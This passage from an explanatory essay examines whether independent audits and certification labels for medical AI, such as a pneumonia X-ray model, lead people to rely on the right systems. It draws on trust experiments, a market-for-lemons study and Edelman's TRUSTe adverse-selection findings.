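The formal proof in the robo-adviser experiment comes closest to an inspection of internals, because proving something about every possible input requires a mathematical description of the model. It did not raise trust, perhaps because few people know what such a proof is. *In seal we trust?* found that participants understood verification labels the least of all the labels but wanted verification the most, so people may like the idea of a deep inspection even if they can't recognise one.

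An experiment could test this. Researchers would describe the same pneumonia model to two groups, with the same miss rate and the same auditor. They would tell one group that the auditor had tested the model on new X-rays, and the other that the auditor had also searched the model's internals for the causes of its errors. If both groups trusted the model equally, a developer seeking patients' trust would have little commercial reason to pay for the second kind of audit, however useful it was.

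### Clinicians

Patients' trust seems to depend heavily on health professionals. In the conjoint experiment, a clinician's presence increased the appeal of a visit more than any single approval or certificate did. In the smartwatch study, having a professional check the results increased people's willingness to use the device more than approval did. Audits may therefore affect patients more by changing doctors' trust than through labels.

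No experiment appears to isolate the effect of an outside audit on clinicians' trust. The debate about clinicians has mostly concerned reasons they can check for themselves. Some doctors may want more than an auditor's verdict, given the algorithm aversion that Hatherley and colleagues describe. Clinicians may also care less than patients about the name on a certificate, because they can compare the model's output with the patient in front of them and can better understand the test results.

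Tausch and colleagues suggest that professional buyers might respond to a formal proof where the public did not, because they know enough to see its value. The same could be true of the people who choose software for hospitals, but nobody seems to have tested this either.

Researchers could test this by giving radiologists a set of X-rays along with the outputs of a model that detects pneumonia. Every radiologist would read that the model misses 5% of cases. A random half of the radiologists would read that the developer had measured this rate, and the other half would read that an independent auditor had. Any difference in how often the two groups followed the model would then be due to who they were told had measured the rate.

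## Does certification lead people to trust the right systems?

Suppose radiologists follow the pneumonia model more often after reading that an outside auditor measured its miss rate. Patients benefit only if the radiologists accept more of its correct outputs without accepting more of its wrong ones. Asking the radiologists how much they trust the model would not show whether they do this. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites experiments in which the difficulty of a task changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they said they trusted it.

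### Counting the right and wrong decisions

Researchers can measure reliance by asking people for their own answer, showing them the AI's answer, and letting them change theirs. The informative cases are those where the two answers differ. People should then switch if the AI is right and keep their own answer if it is wrong.

Suppose a radiologist and the pneumonia model disagree about 30 X-rays. Without a label, the radiologist accepts 60% of the model's correct outputs and 40% of its wrong ones. A certification label raises both figures to 80%. The effect on patients depends on how good the model is:

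| Disagreements in which the model is right | Correct final diagnoses without the label | Correct final diagnoses with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 30 | 18 | 21 |
| 20 of 30 | 18 | 18 |
| 10 of 30 | 18 | 12 |

The label makes the radiologist follow the model more often in all three rows. Patients benefit only in the first row, and in the last row the label leads to six fewer correct diagnoses.

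Many studies do not measure whether people trust the right systems. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) criticize researchers for often judging calibration from overall trust ratings, without comparing those ratings with the system's performance. Most of the experiments in which labels raised trust have this weakness, because their AI systems were imaginary and had no performance to compare with the ratings.

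A certificate also applies to a whole system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes tools that give advice, where the user decides case by case, from systems such as self-driving cars, where the user decides whether to hand over the whole task. A certificate can help a hospital choose a model, but a radiologist cannot use even an accurate one to identify which of today's outputs are wrong.

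### Trust before and after using a certified system

Magdalena Wischnewski and others tested what happens when people use a certified system that turns out to be unreliable. According to *Certified But Imperfect*, OwnYourAI's summary of the research, 644 online participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The systems varied in whether they were certified and whether they were reliable.

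Before anyone had used the systems, average trust was 3.53 for certified systems and 3.19 for uncertified ones. The certificate also reduced vigilance (how closely people intended to watch for mistakes) from 3.87 to 3.67. Nobody could yet tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, so the certificate raised trust in both.

Afterwards, the certificate no longer directly affected trust or vigilance, and the system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. The certificate still affected trust indirectly. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

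The certificate also made people with an unreliable system more likely to follow its correct advice. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting wrong advice. Someone who followed every piece of advice would get a perfect score on this measure. The summary gives no figures for how often people rejected wrong advice, so the certificate may have made them follow the system more whether it was right or wrong.

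Reassuringly, experience outweighed the certificate within a single session, but clinicians may learn much more slowly. A doctor who uses the pneumonia model may not find out for weeks, if ever, that it missed a case. Until then, the doctor trusts the model more and is less vigilant because of the certificate. A patient who has only one X-ray never gets enough experience with the model to outweigh the certificate.

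### Choosing from a market with bad systems in it

A certificate could also help people avoid bad systems before they use them. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested this with a simulated market based on the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" theory. In such a market, buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones, so bad products can drive out good ones.

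The 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were genuine. For each decision, they could answer themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. After every decision, participants learned whether the answer was correct and received a new set of ten systems.

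The researchers varied the number of bad systems and what participants could see. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the bad ones. The label therefore worked like an auditor who wrongly passes some systems. Participants knew how often the label was misleading.

| Bad systems among the ten | Chance that a system with a high label is good | Share of decisions handed to an AI, with or without labels | Extra correct answers per ten decisions with labels |
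|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 33% | 0.3, possibly chance |

The labels led people to better systems. When there were three bad systems, the labels reduced the odds of handing a decision to a bad one by a factor of about 11. The factor was about 2.5 with six bad systems and 2.2 with nine. People who had labels and faced six bad systems did about as well as people who had no labels and faced three.

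The labels helped people choose between AI systems, but not decide whether any was worth using. They made no clear difference to how often people used an AI. With nine bad systems, even choosing one with a high label gave only a 34% chance of a correct answer, so most participants would have done better on their own. Participants still let an AI make a third of their decisions.

Participants overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and 30 rounds of experience hardly improved their estimates. Experience helped more in the bacteria experiment, probably because people there could get to know one system. A hospital that buys a new AI product every few years is in a situation closer to the market experiment.

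Of the 330 participants, 30 saw everything they needed to identify the one good system among nine bad ones. They almost always avoided the bad systems, and they got about three more answers right in every ten than people without labels. Yet they handed over only 58% of their decisions, and so got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants were overconfident, wanted to stay in control or still distrusted AI. Even complete information about quality would therefore not lead people to trust systems exactly as much as they should.

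The experiment's conditions favored labels more than a real market would. Hospitals seldom know how often an auditor passes bad systems. Sellers in the experiment also had no say in whether their systems got a label, whereas in a voluntary scheme they decide whether to apply.

### How bad websites came to have more seals

Websites have carried privacy and trust seals since the 1990s. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, let companies display its seal if they met its privacy rules and paid up to $7,999 a year. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, compared sites with the seal to sites without it.

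Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, to find out which sites deserved trust. SiteAdvisor's software tested websites automatically. It gave each site a new email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed the site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman had results for about half a million popular sites.

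| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. One company with the seal, Direct Revenue, made advertising software that was known to install itself without consent and was sometimes disguised as a printer driver.

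Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. Dishonest sites have a strong reason to seek a seal because it makes them look honest. A strict issuer would turn them away, but TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. It had reportedly revoked only two certifications in ten years. It decided that none of the 3,416 complaints it received from 2003 on required a member to change anything.

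The same thing could happen with medical AI. Suppose that in the earlier market of 800 sound and 200 unsound systems, developers submit all the unsound systems for labelling but only 300 of the sound ones, because the others sell well without a label. If the lenient auditor examines them, 64% of the labelled systems will be sound, compared with 93% of the unlabelled ones, so hospitals would do better to choose unlabelled systems. With the strict auditor, the figures are 88% and 76%, so labelled systems are the better choice. Compulsory inspection prevents this selection because developers have to submit all their sound systems too.

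A worthless seal can survive for years if users are slow to notice. TRUSTe's first members were mostly reputable companies, and later members could benefit from the reputation those companies had built. None of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 that had it in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate.

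TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion when an early version came out. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Those changes may have been real improvements, but a 12% failure rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many applicants deserved to fail. A better defence is that TRUSTe's rules covered privacy and did not limit advertising software or the number of emails. Some of the sites that failed SiteAdvisor's tests may have met every rule behind the seal, though most users would not have known that the seal covered only privacy.

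BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail. Its sites did slightly better than average, but there were only 287 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Its checks were slow and created a backlog. It later closed the privacy seal to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined.

### When people doubt the seal

TRUSTe's reputation eventually suffered. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $200,000 after it failed to carry out promised yearly checks of more than 1,000 websites. In *Why So Skeptical?*, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) recount this case and test how such news affects people's trust.

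In one study, 757 US adults saw the website of an invented cloud storage service, MyCloudDrive, with an invented seal. All but a control group then read one of four versions of a magazine article, which described the seal as reliable or unreliable and its issuer as credible or not. Users have good reason to care about both, since reliability concerns whether the seal matches the facts, and credibility concerns whether the issuer is competent, honest and unbiased.

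People who thought the seal was unreliable or its issuer was not credible became sceptical. Sceptical people felt less protected by MyCloudDrive, mistrusted it more and were more likely to think it was trying to manipulate them. A seal can therefore damage a company's reputation if its issuer loses credibility.

This scepticism is useful when a seal is worthless, and the experiment suggests that people will use information about an auditor if they are given it. But participants' doubts about the issuer spread to the company, though the article gave no evidence that its service was bad. If the lenient auditor were exposed, developers who had bought its certificates for sound systems would lose the public's trust along with its other clients. Scepticism also depends on someone finding out and publishing the facts, and TRUSTe was not fined until eight years after Edelman's data.

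### What people think a certificate means

Even an honest certificate from a strict auditor can mislead people who assume it covers more than the auditor tested. Lins and colleagues cite a survey from 2000 in which more than half of consumers wrongly believed that the organisation behind a web seal approved of the company's business practices.

People expect a lot from AI certificates. OwnYourAI summarises interviews with 15 experts and 15 lay people, who agreed that certification should be compulsory for high-risk AI and specific to its use, with real-world tests, frequent checks and stronger government oversight. The lay people emphasised strict laws and penalties more than the experts did, and said little about technical methods. For medicine, the experts wanted certification to measure how well the clinician and the AI perform together.

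Few current audits do all this. The table compares what a patient might reasonably assume about the pneumonia model with what its earlier certificate would establish.

| What a patient might assume | What the auditor established |
|---|---|
| The model works for people like me | It missed 50 of 1,000 adult cases; the auditor did not test it on children |
| It works with this hospital's equipment | The auditor did not test it on portable scanners |
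| My doctor makes better decisions with it | Nothing, because the auditor tested the model alone |
| Somebody is still checking it | Version 3.1 passed once, up to 12 months ago |
| The certifier will answer for a mistake | Nothing, unless a law or contract says so |

The last assumption was badly wrong for web seals. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, according to Edelman, although users had no other use for the seals.

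Specialists are also still working out what an AI certificate should cover, so patients can hardly be expected to know. Autischer (2025) tried to certify an existing open-source system, mainly using a catalogue of criteria from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, partly to find out where certification runs into difficulty.

### What might close the gap

A certificate could state which claim the auditor tested, on which version and date, for which patients, and what failures the auditor found. This would correct several of the assumptions in the table, but no experiment seems to have tested whether a certificate with these details makes people better at accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

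Some evidence supports simpler kinds of disclosure. The market experiment shows that people can use an accuracy label even when it is sometimes misleading. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to spot lies with the help of AI advisers of different quality. When they did not know the quality of a poor adviser, they did worse than they would have alone, but they recovered once they learned how poor it was. This is a strong argument for publishing bad results, which a pass-only label leaves out.

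A graded label can show poor results without much text. *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2025) examined labels with three levels as an alternative to a pass mark. Grades would help a hospital compare products, but they can still mislead buyers who do not know what the grades measure.

But more information does not always help. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* notes that people who know little about AI, or who misjudge their own ability, may rely on it badly even with extra guidance. Erlei and colleagues therefore favour a few facts people can act on over exhaustive reports. Developers may resist stating an audit's limits, because a plain warning could cancel the increase in trust they paid for, as may have happened with the TÜV certificate.

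Edelman proposes that courts hold certifiers liable for negligent certifications and that regulators make them publish complaints about the companies they have certified. Either change would give certifiers a reason to refuse bad applicants. The label would then be more accurate, which would help even people who never read the details.

Software could also show the details only when they matter. Erlei and colleagues recommend putting information about quality next to the decision, where users will see it. For an X-ray from a portable scanner, for instance, the pneumonia model's screen could display a warning that the auditor had not tested the model on such images. Most certificates give the same information for every patient, but this warning would appear only for patients whose results the audit did not cover.
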